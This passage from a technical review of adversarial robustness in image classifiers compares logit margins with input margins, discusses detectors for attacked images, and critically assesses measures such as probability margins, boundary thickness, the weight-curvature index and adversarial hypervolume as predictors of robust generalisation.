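For the two weak networks, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network to predict the input margin from the final hidden features, and called its output a pseudo-margin. The additional network had five layers of 512 units. They used 5,000 training images with FAB distances, setting aside 1,000 of them for validation.

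On test images, τ rose to 0.57 for MMA and 0.62 for DyART. The AUROC rose to 88.5% for MMA and 93.7% for DyART, and the share of robust images flagged fell to 51.1% and 33.0%, respectively. The features therefore contain information about distance that the logit margin does not.

DyART's result is close to MART's with the plain logit margin, while MMA's is still much worse. Any systematic error in FAB also carries over to the pseudo-margin. If FAB overestimates the margins of a recognisable group of images, the additional network can learn to overestimate them too, and its τ will be misleadingly high.

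### Why the two margins might agree

A Lipschitz bound, $\phi(x) \le L\,R(x)$, does not guarantee that logit margins rank points in the same order as input margins. It limits how large the logit margin can be at a given distance from the boundary, but not how small. With $L = 1$, one image could have an input margin of 0.2 and a logit margin of 0.2, and another an input margin of 0.5 and a logit margin of 0.1. Both satisfy the bound, but the image with the smaller input margin has the larger logit margin.

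Using logit margins to rank images by input margin requires both a lower and an upper bound. Suppose $\ell\,R(x) \le \phi(x) \le L\,R(x)$ for every image, where $R(x)$ is the input margin and $\phi(x)$ is the logit margin. If one image's input margin is more than $L/\ell$ times another's, its logit margin must also be larger. With $L = 2\ell$, logit margins can misorder two images only if their input margins are within a factor of two of each other.

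Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that robust networks come close to this because their feature extractor is approximately a local isometry. This means that it preserves distances up to a constant factor κ, at least at right angles to the boundary:

$$\|x - x'\|_p = \kappa\,\|h(x) - h(x')\|_p,$$

where $h(x)$ is the vector of final hidden features. The closest boundary point in input space then corresponds to the closest one in feature space, and the distances are proportional. If the class weight vectors are also evenly spaced, the logit margin is proportional to the input margin.

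In their measurements, images farther from the boundary in input space also moved farther in feature space on the way to it and had larger logit margins. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it, because the factor κ also has to be about the same for every image. If κ were 1 around one image and 3 around another, the network could preserve relative distances perfectly within each neighbourhood and the ranking could still be wrong.

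A network doesn't have to behave this way. Asante and colleagues proved that for any two target values, there is a classifier and a point where the logit margin exceeds the first value and the logits change faster than the second somewhere nearby. Their theorem shows that such cases can exist, but not that the boundary is close to the point. The high τ values suggest that adversarial training seldom produces networks in which such cases dominate.

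Very long training could weaken the agreement. When a network trains far beyond zero training error, the features of each class tend to shrink towards a single point (neural collapse). If the collapse were complete, all images of a class would have the same logit margin whatever their distance from the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues note that real networks don't collapse completely, and that the remaining differences between images may encode their distances. They did not measure how τ changes as collapse progresses.

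### Larger images, medical slides and shifted data

The rankings also agreed on larger images. Five robust ImageNet networks, measured on 1,000 images, had τ between 0.63 and 0.78 and AUROC at 4/255 between 91.0% and 96.3%. The lowest values came from the only vision transformer among the five, which was also the most robust. Transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had τ between 0.71 and 0.81, so the architecture alone probably doesn't explain the low values.

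Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, applied the idea to microscope slides of lung cancer. Their method gives slides with small logit margins more weight in training and adds a loss intended to counter neural collapse. They report a τ of 0.88 on training slides and 0.64 on validation slides, which they present as evidence that the method is robust.

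Those figures compare the logit margin with the margin in feature space. The formula above already relates the two, and with evenly spaced weight vectors τ would be exactly 1, however close the boundary was in input space. The study reports no adversarial attacks or input margins, so it doesn't show whether the logit margin identifies vulnerable slides. Accuracy fell from about 95% to between 73% and 80% on slides from another source, but the study doesn't report whether the margin rankings still held for those slides.

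Ngnawé and colleagues left shifted data to future work as well, and no later study seems to have measured τ on it. The closest evidence comes from mild random changes tested on networks without adversarial training. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) applied six small changes to each image, such as a two-degree rotation, slight blur and JPEG compression. The predicted label changed mostly on images with small logit margins. How far the logits moved was almost unrelated to the logit margin, so the margin largely determined which labels changed.

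They turned this into a guarantee. A label can change only if the logit margin is at most √2 times the distance the logits move. On 1,000 unlabelled images, they recorded the largest such movement for each image and chose a threshold that only about 5% of the images exceeded. They certify a new image if its logit margin is above the threshold. The chance that an image is certified and one of the six changes still alters its label is then at most 5%. In 84 runs, the highest rate was 0.3%.

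In exchange for its guarantee, the rule leaves many images uncertified. It certified 63.5% of images for transformers on STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes, but only 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images it certified less than 1%. None of those certified images changed label, but there were too few for this to be a strong test. The guarantee also assumes that new images resemble the calibration images, and it doesn't cover an attacker who searches for the worst perturbation.

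### Vulnerable inputs and attacked inputs

Detecting unmodified images that an attacker could break is related to detecting images that have already been attacked, because successfully attacked images also have small input margins. If an attack within budget ε turns $x$ into $\hat{x}$ and changes its label, then $x$ is within ε of $\hat{x}$ and has a different label, so the input margin of $\hat{x}$ is at most ε. If a network were margin-consistent on attacked images as well as clean ones, the threshold that flags vulnerable clean images would also flag every successful attack.

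Ngnawé and colleagues found that at least 99% of the adversarial examples from their distance measurements had logit margins below each network's threshold. This is an easy case because the FAB attack stops almost exactly at the boundary, where the logit margin is zero. An attacker who uses the whole budget can go well past the boundary.

In networks without adversarial training, the logits of attacked images wrongly suggest large margins. Kalita and Singh attacked 14 such CIFAR-10 networks with PGD and used the highest predicted probability to tell attacked images from clean ones. The AUROC was 0.37 at a budget of 2/255 and 0.02 at 8/255, below the 0.5 of a random guess, because the attacked images received more confident predictions than the clean ones. Every successfully attacked image lay within the attack budget of the boundary, so high confidence did not indicate a large margin. It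 is unclear how far this applies to robust networks, whose logits change less over the same distance.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, from October 2026, uses a short attack to detect attacked inputs. It starts from a limit on the attacked image's logit margin. Let $q$ be the lead of the predicted class over the next one. A successful attack has to erase the original lead $q(x)$ and build up a new one, $q(\hat{x})$. The ℓ2 Lipschitz bound limits the total change to $\sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon$, so

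$$q(\hat{x}) \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon - q(x).$$

The detector sees neither $x$ nor a useful value of $L$. In the simpler of its two versions, it runs a ten-step attack from the input $u$ that it receives, which gives a second point $u'$ within the budget. With $q$ now always measured for the class predicted at $u$, it estimates $L' = (q(u) - q(u'))/(\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon)$ and rejects the input if

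$$q(u) + q(u') \le \sqrt{2}\,L'\,\varepsilon.$$

Substituting $L'$ turns the right-hand side into $q(u) - q(u')$, and the condition simplifies to $q(u') \le 0$. The detector rejects an input exactly when, after a ten-step attack, its predicted class no longer scores above every other class. This directly tests whether the input's margin is below ε.

This explains its false alarms. On a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, it caught every attacked image but also rejected 92.7% of clean ones. After adversarial training at the same budget, it caught 98.4% of attacked images and rejected 29.8% of clean ones. The paper counts a rejected clean image as an error, but the rejection is a correct warning for someone looking for vulnerable points. The fall from 92.7% to 29.8% mainly indicates that adversarial training raised many clean images' margins above 0.5. The second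 version, which also climbs to a nearby point with a high logit margin, rejected similar shares of clean images, 93.6% before adversarial training and 32.2% after.

The paper also reports tests against an attacker who knows about the detector and maximizes the wrong class's lead. On CIFAR-10 the detector still caught every attempt, and on ImageNet at most 2.8% of attempts both changed the label and escaped the simpler version of the detector. The rule depends on whether a ten-step attack succeeds, so a harder test would search for inputs where that attack stalls, as it does under gradient masking.

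An attacker can defeat a detector based on mild changes by optimizing for stability under those changes. In a test of four networks by Kalita and Singh, a score for how stable the prediction was under their six changes detected ordinary PGD attacks at 4/255 with an AUROC of 0.81. When the attack also had to keep its new label stable, the AUROC fell to 0.09, meaning that attacked images usually looked more stable than clean ones. However, only 6% of these attacks changed the prediction, compared with 98% of the ordinary attacks.

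## Do margin measures predict a model's robustness on new data?

*Fantastic Robustness Measures* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) tested, on 1,344 networks, whether margins and other measures taken on training images predict how well a network resists attacks on new images. Networks with larger probability margins on attacked training images lost more robustness between training and test images, and Kim and colleagues concluded that enlarging margins beyond a certain point does harm. But networks with larger margins were also usually more robust on test images.

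### The 1,344 networks

Kim and colleagues trained every network on CIFAR-10 and varied eight settings. The networks were a ResNet-18 and two wide ResNets, each trained with ordinary training, plain adversarial training, TRADES or MART. The three adversarial methods used either one or ten attack steps, which gives seven training options including ordinary training. The other settings were the batch size (four values) and whether to use data augmentation, extra images, early stopping and adversarial weight perturbation, which also shifts the network's weights to raise the loss. These five settings have 64 combinations, so the total is 3 × 7 × 64 = 1,344 networks, 192 of them with ordinary training.

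They attacked training and test images with ten-step PGD at 8/255. Some networks resisted the attack on every training image, but none resisted it on more than about 65% of test images. The robust generalisation gap, which is robust accuracy on training images minus robust accuracy on test images, ranged from 0 to 70 percentage points.

They then computed 17 measures on the training images, and eight of those on attacked versions of the images as well. They compared each measure with the gap using Kendall's τ, here over pairs of networks instead of pairs of images. They also compared the measures with robust accuracy on test images. The table gives the results for some of the measures across all networks.

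| Measure on training images | τ with the gap | τ with test robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability margin, attacked images | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Average cross-entropy, attacked images | −0.78 | −0.58 |
| Average probability margin, clean images | 0.24 | −0.14 |
| Inverse margin, attacked images | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Inverse margin, clean images | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Boundary thickness | −0.02 | 0.32 |
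| Change in output under attack (KL divergence) | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Size of the input gradient, clean images | −0.42 | −0.17 |

A τ of 0.79 means that the network with the larger margins on attacked training images also had the larger gap in about nine out of ten pairs of networks. A τ of 0.60 means that the network with the larger margins also had the higher robust accuracy on test images in about four out of five pairs.

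### Why a large gap can accompany good robustness

The probability margin on an attacked training image is positive exactly when the attack has failed, so the average margin is a graded version of robust accuracy on the training set. The gap is that accuracy minus robust accuracy on the test set. Fitting the attacked training images better therefore widens the gap unless test accuracy rises as much.

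Suppose one network has a robust accuracy of 60% on training images and 50% on test images, and another has 95% and 55%. The second network has larger training margins and is robust on more test images, even though the gap between its training and test accuracy is 40 points instead of 10. A network with no robustness has a gap of zero. Likewise, the networks in the table with lower KL divergence, meaning their outputs changed less under attack, had larger gaps and were more robust on test images.

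Kim and colleagues measured the correlation without the least robust networks, keeping only those with an average cross-entropy of at most 1.5 on attacked training images. The τ between the margin and the gap was still 0.76, so the 192 networks with ordinary training don't explain the correlation by themselves.

They also grouped the networks by this cross-entropy, in steps of 0.1, and measured the correlation within each group. The margin's τ with the gap fell from 0.79 to 0.13, so the margin was only weakly related to the gap among networks that fitted the attacked training images about equally well. This is a severe control, because the margin and the cross-entropy are computed from the same probabilities, and holding the cross-entropy nearly constant removes most of the variation in the margin.

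The networks that were most robust on test images provide better evidence of harm. Their average cross-entropy on attacked training images was mostly between 0.5 and 1.0, which corresponds to a typical true-class probability of 61% to 37%. Networks with a lower training loss had larger margins on the training images but were generally less robust on new ones. This pattern matches robust overfitting, and the larger margins may be only a symptom, since prolonged training could both enlarge them and reduce robustness on new images.

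The finding also does not show that larger input margins are harmful, because Kim and colleagues did not measure how far any image was from the decision boundary. The probability margin depends on the scale of the logits, so it can grow while the boundary stays still. It also uses a single perturbation budget, so it can't directly distinguish an image with an input margin of 9/255 from one with an input margin of 20/255.

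Test robust accuracy matters more than the gap when choosing between networks, but it proved much harder to predict. In a linear regression on the more robust networks, the average cross-entropy and the probability margin on attacked images together explained 91% of the variation in the gap. A similar regression for test robust accuracy explained only 24%. The best predictor of test robust accuracy, how much random noise the weights can tolerate before accuracy on attacked images drops, explained 48%.

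Kim and colleagues considered the size of the input gradient the most reliable measure of the gap, because its τ was still −0.35 among networks with similar cross-entropy. Networks with larger gradients tended to have smaller gaps, and the researchers suggest that the gradient could be useful for regularising training. But the gradient of the cross-entropy nearly vanishes when a network gives an image's true class a probability close to 1, as an overfitted network does for many of its training images. A small gradient may therefore be another sign of a close fit to the training set, and the correlation doesn't show that making gradients larger would improve robustness.

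### The inverse margin's misleading sign

Averages can hide the most vulnerable images, so Kim and colleagues also computed the inverse margin, $1/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the 10th percentile of the probability margins on the training images. In the table, the inverse margin correlates positively with test robust accuracy, which seems to mean that networks with a smaller margin at this percentile are more robust.

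The square is largely responsible, because it discards the sign of γ:

| 10th-percentile margin γ | −1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse margin | 1 | 4 | 100 | 100 | 4 | 1 |

A network with ordinary training misclassifies almost all attacked images with high confidence, so its γ is close to −1 and its inverse margin is close to 1, the lowest possible value. As robustness on the training set improves, γ rises towards zero and the inverse margin increases sharply. The inverse margin peaks when the attack succeeds on about 10% of training images, then falls as robustness improves further. A completely vulnerable network and one that classifies every attacked training image correctly with near certainty therefore both have an inverse margin close to 1.

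Ordinary training usually gives almost every clean training image a margin close to 1, which puts the inverse margin near its minimum even though the network has no robustness. Adversarially trained networks are less confident about clean images, so their inverse margins are higher. The correlation of 0.44 on clean images probably reflects this difference between kinds of training more than any benefit of small margins. When only networks with a cross-entropy of at most 1.5 were included, τ between the inverse margin on attacked images and the gap fell from 0.35 to −0.01.

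### Boundary thickness and the effect of pooling

The introduction of boundary thickness by Yang, Khanna and colleagues in 2020 came with the claim that thin boundaries lead to poor robustness and a large gap. To compute it, one takes an image $x$ and an attacked version $x^*$ that the network labels differently, and follows the straight line between them. Let $g$ be the probability of the class predicted at $x$ minus the probability of the class predicted at $x^*$. The thickness is the length of the part of the line where $g$ lies between two fixed values, which Kim and colleagues set to 0 and 0.75:

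$$\|x - x^*\|_2 \int_0^1 \mathbf{1}\{0 < g(\lambda x + (1-\lambda)x^*) < 0.75\}\, d\lambda.$$

They averaged this over the images on which an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 1 succeeded.

In a two-class network, $g$ reaches 0.75 when the logit margin is log 7, or about 1.95. If the logit margin starts above 1.95 and falls at a steady rate $s$ per unit of distance, the thickness is $1.95/s$. For example, an image whose logit margin starts at 4 and falls at a rate of 5 has an input margin of 0.8 and a thickness of 0.39.

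Thickness had almost no correlation with the gap across all 1,344 networks (τ = −0.02). Among those with plain adversarial training, however, the correlation was strong and in the direction that Yang, Khanna and colleagues had predicted. Their experiments had also used only plain adversarial training. The scale of the logits may explain the difference, because it affects thickness even when the boundary doesn't move. TRADES and MART add terms that penalise changes in the output under attack, which can make the probabilities change more gradually near the boundary. Thickness would then differ between methods for reasons unrelated to the gap. Kim and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

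An invented example shows how a relationship can hold within each training method and vanish when the methods are combined:

| Training method | Network | Thickness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.6 | 30 points |
| A | 2 | 0.8 | 20 points |
| B | 3 | 1.2 | 40 points |
| B | 4 | 1.4 | 25 points |

Within each method, the network with the thicker boundary has the smaller gap, so τ is −1 for both methods. In three of the four pairs that mix methods, the network with the thicker boundary has the larger gap. Over all six pairs, the network with the thicker boundary has the larger gap in three and the smaller gap in three, so τ is 0. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled.

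Kim and colleagues looked for such hidden trends by holding one training choice fixed, computing τ over all the networks that shared it, and averaging τ over the possible values of that choice. They found this way that thickness predicts robustness for plain adversarial training. But each correlation still pools networks that differ in the other seven choices, so Simpson's paradox can also affect this statistic.

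A more controlled comparison changes one choice and keeps the other seven the same. The average τ between the probability margin on attacked images and the gap was then between 0.59 and 0.84, depending on which choice varied. The main correlation is therefore not an artefact of pooling, although it varied widely between groups of networks. When only the number of attack steps differed, the network with the larger training margins was also more robust on test images in about 96% of pairs.

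### Other networks and stronger attacks

Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on more than 100 models from RobustBench, including transformers, covering CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The average probability margins on clean and attacked images again correlated with the gap on all three datasets. RobustBench doesn't record every training choice, so they couldn't run a controlled comparison on these models.

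PGD with ten steps is a weak test, and gradient masking could distort both the measures and the gap. Running AutoAttack on all 1,344 networks would have taken at least a year with six graphics processors, so Kim and colleagues compared the two attacks on 30 RobustBench models for CIFAR-10. For 28 of them, the gap under PGD was almost proportional to the gap under AutoAttack. One of the two exceptions was the network trained with MMA, whose robustness earlier tests had also overestimated.

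No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the large comparison using AutoAttack on every network, or using input margins measured with a minimum-norm attack. Such a study could test whether knowing the input margins of training images, and not only the share above 8/255, helps predict the margins of test images.

### Lessons from ordinary accuracy

Researchers have studied margins as predictors of ordinary test accuracy for longer than as predictors of robustness. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* uses the linear distance formula to estimate the margins of only the correctly classified training images, at the input and at three hidden layers. It summarises each layer's margins with five numbers: the median, the two quartiles and two limits that mark the usual range. A linear regression on the logarithms of these 20 numbers then predicts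 the gap between training and test accuracy. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the predictions correlated very strongly with the actual gap.

Margins at a single layer were not enough to predict test accuracy. Three convolutional networks all had close to 100% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training set, but their test accuracies were 55.2%, 70.6% and 85.1%. The worst had learned from data with 20% wrong labels. The best network had larger hidden-layer margins than the worst, but slightly smaller input margins. An average input margin can therefore be a poor guide to ordinary accuracy, even when margins elsewhere in the network are informative. These networks had no adversarial training, and the experiment didn't test their robustness.

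A useful measure should also stay about the same when test performance does. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, checked this by training networks on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST with different learning rates, optimisers, stopping rules and random seeds. They paired networks that had the same architecture and dataset and test errors within one percentage point of each other, then recorded the factor by which each measure typically differed within a pair.

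| Measure | Typical factor between networks with similar test error |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 1 |
| Inverse margin | 1.2 |
| Path norm divided by margin | 2.6 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Product of the layers' spectral norms | about $10^{28}$ |

The inverse margin, which again uses a low percentile of the training margins, was among the steadier measures. But with a tenfold higher learning rate, it stopped declining as the training set grew, without any matching change in accuracy. A 20% difference in margin between two networks is therefore weak evidence that one will do better on new data. Stability also isn't enough to make a measure useful, since the number of parameters is perfectly stable but can't be used to distinguish between two training runs of the same network.

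The path norm sums a network's outputs after squaring all its weights and setting every input to 1. Among Kim and colleagues' more robust networks, it correlated with the gap (τ = 0.63), but this promising result may depend on the training recipe. All those networks were trained with stochastic gradient descent, with or without weight perturbation. When Zhang and Louis switched a ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST from stochastic gradient descent to the Adam optimiser, the path norm for small training sets dropped from about 100,000 to about 0.1, while the test error barely changed. They didn't study adversarial training, but the correlation might not hold after a similar switch there.

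### Weight size and curvature

One newer measure of robust generalisation leaves margins out altogether. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, proposed

$$\mathrm{WCI} = \sum_k \sqrt{\|W_k\|_F^2 \; \mathrm{Tr}(H_k)},$$

where $\|W_k\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared weights in layer $k$, and $\mathrm{Tr}(H_k)$ is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each of those weights. A large value means that the weights are large, that the loss curves sharply as they change, or both.

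The formula comes from a bound on the gap for networks with random noise in their weights. If the noise in a layer has variance $\sigma^2$, the layer contributes two terms,

$$\frac{\|W_k\|_F^2}{2\lambda\sigma^2} + \sigma^2\, \mathrm{Tr}(H_k),$$

where λ is a constant of the bound. More noise makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The best choice of $\sigma^2$ gives $\sqrt{2/\lambda}$ times that layer's term in the index. The product also has the advantage of not changing when one layer's weights are doubled and the next layer's are halved, which leaves a ReLU network's outputs the same if it has no bias terms. However, the full bound contains a further term for the effect of the noise on new data, which Xu and Zhang drop on the assumption that it shrinks along with the others. The index is therefore not a guarantee.

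In their main experiment, Xu and Zhang adversarially trained one ResNet-18 on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The index and the gap showed similar trends during training, particularly during robust overfitting. Following single networks gives weaker evidence than comparing many networks, because a cut in the learning rate changes many quantities at once, and any of them could appear to track the gap. The index also fluctuated widely, and Xu and Zhang could not explain why.

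When the index controlled the learning rate in the later part of training, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 52.98% at the end of training, compared with 46.35% under the standard schedule. Stopping the standard run at its best point would have given 53.04%, and the best point of the new schedule was 53.80%. Most of the benefit therefore came from avoiding the late decline, which early stopping also does. Thresholds from 10 to 100 for the index gave similar results, so the index's exact value may matter less than the lower learning rate it triggers.

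### Confidence across a range of budgets

Guo, Gong and colleagues, in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, proposed a different kind of measure, the adversarial hypervolume, which describes robustness on test images directly instead of predicting it from training images. For each perturbation size $z$, an attack searches for the lowest confidence $F(z)$ that the network can be made to give the true class. The hypervolume is approximately the area under this curve up to the budget:

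$$\int_0^{\varepsilon} F(z)\, dz.$$

If $F$ is the probability margin, with negative values set to zero, the curve reaches zero at the input margin $R(x)$. Replacing $F$ with 1 wherever it is positive would give an area of exactly $\min\{R(x), \varepsilon\}$. Averaging this area over images would give the average input margin, with each image's margin capped at the budget $\varepsilon$. The hypervolume instead weights each distance by confidence, so it again depends on the scale of the logits.

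Suppose two networks both have an input margin of 6/255 on an image. As the perturbation grows from zero to 6/255, the probability margin falls linearly from 0.9 to zero in one network and from 0.3 to zero in the other. At a budget of 8/255, the areas under these lines are 2.7 and 0.9 in units of 1/255, even though the image is equally robust in both networks at every budget.

For their main results, Guo and colleagues used another confidence score, $1 + \log p_y / \log m$, where $m$ is the number of classes. With ten classes, the score is zero when the true class has probability 0.1 and one when it has probability 1. Misclassified images can also add to the hypervolume, since an image with probability 0.3 for the true class and 0.5 for a wrong one scores 0.48.

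Guo and colleagues tested RobustBench models on CIFAR-10 with the two PGD attacks from AutoAttack. Overall, hypervolume agreed with robust accuracy. Under ℓ∞ attacks, it was 0.09 for a network with ordinary training and above 0.6 for most defended networks. But the two measures could rank strong networks differently. One WideResNet-28-10 had a robust accuracy of 72.35% at 8/255 and a hypervolume of 0.70, while a WideResNet-34-10 had a robust accuracy of 60.27% and a hypervolume of 0.75. They suggest that some of the more robust networks are less confident.
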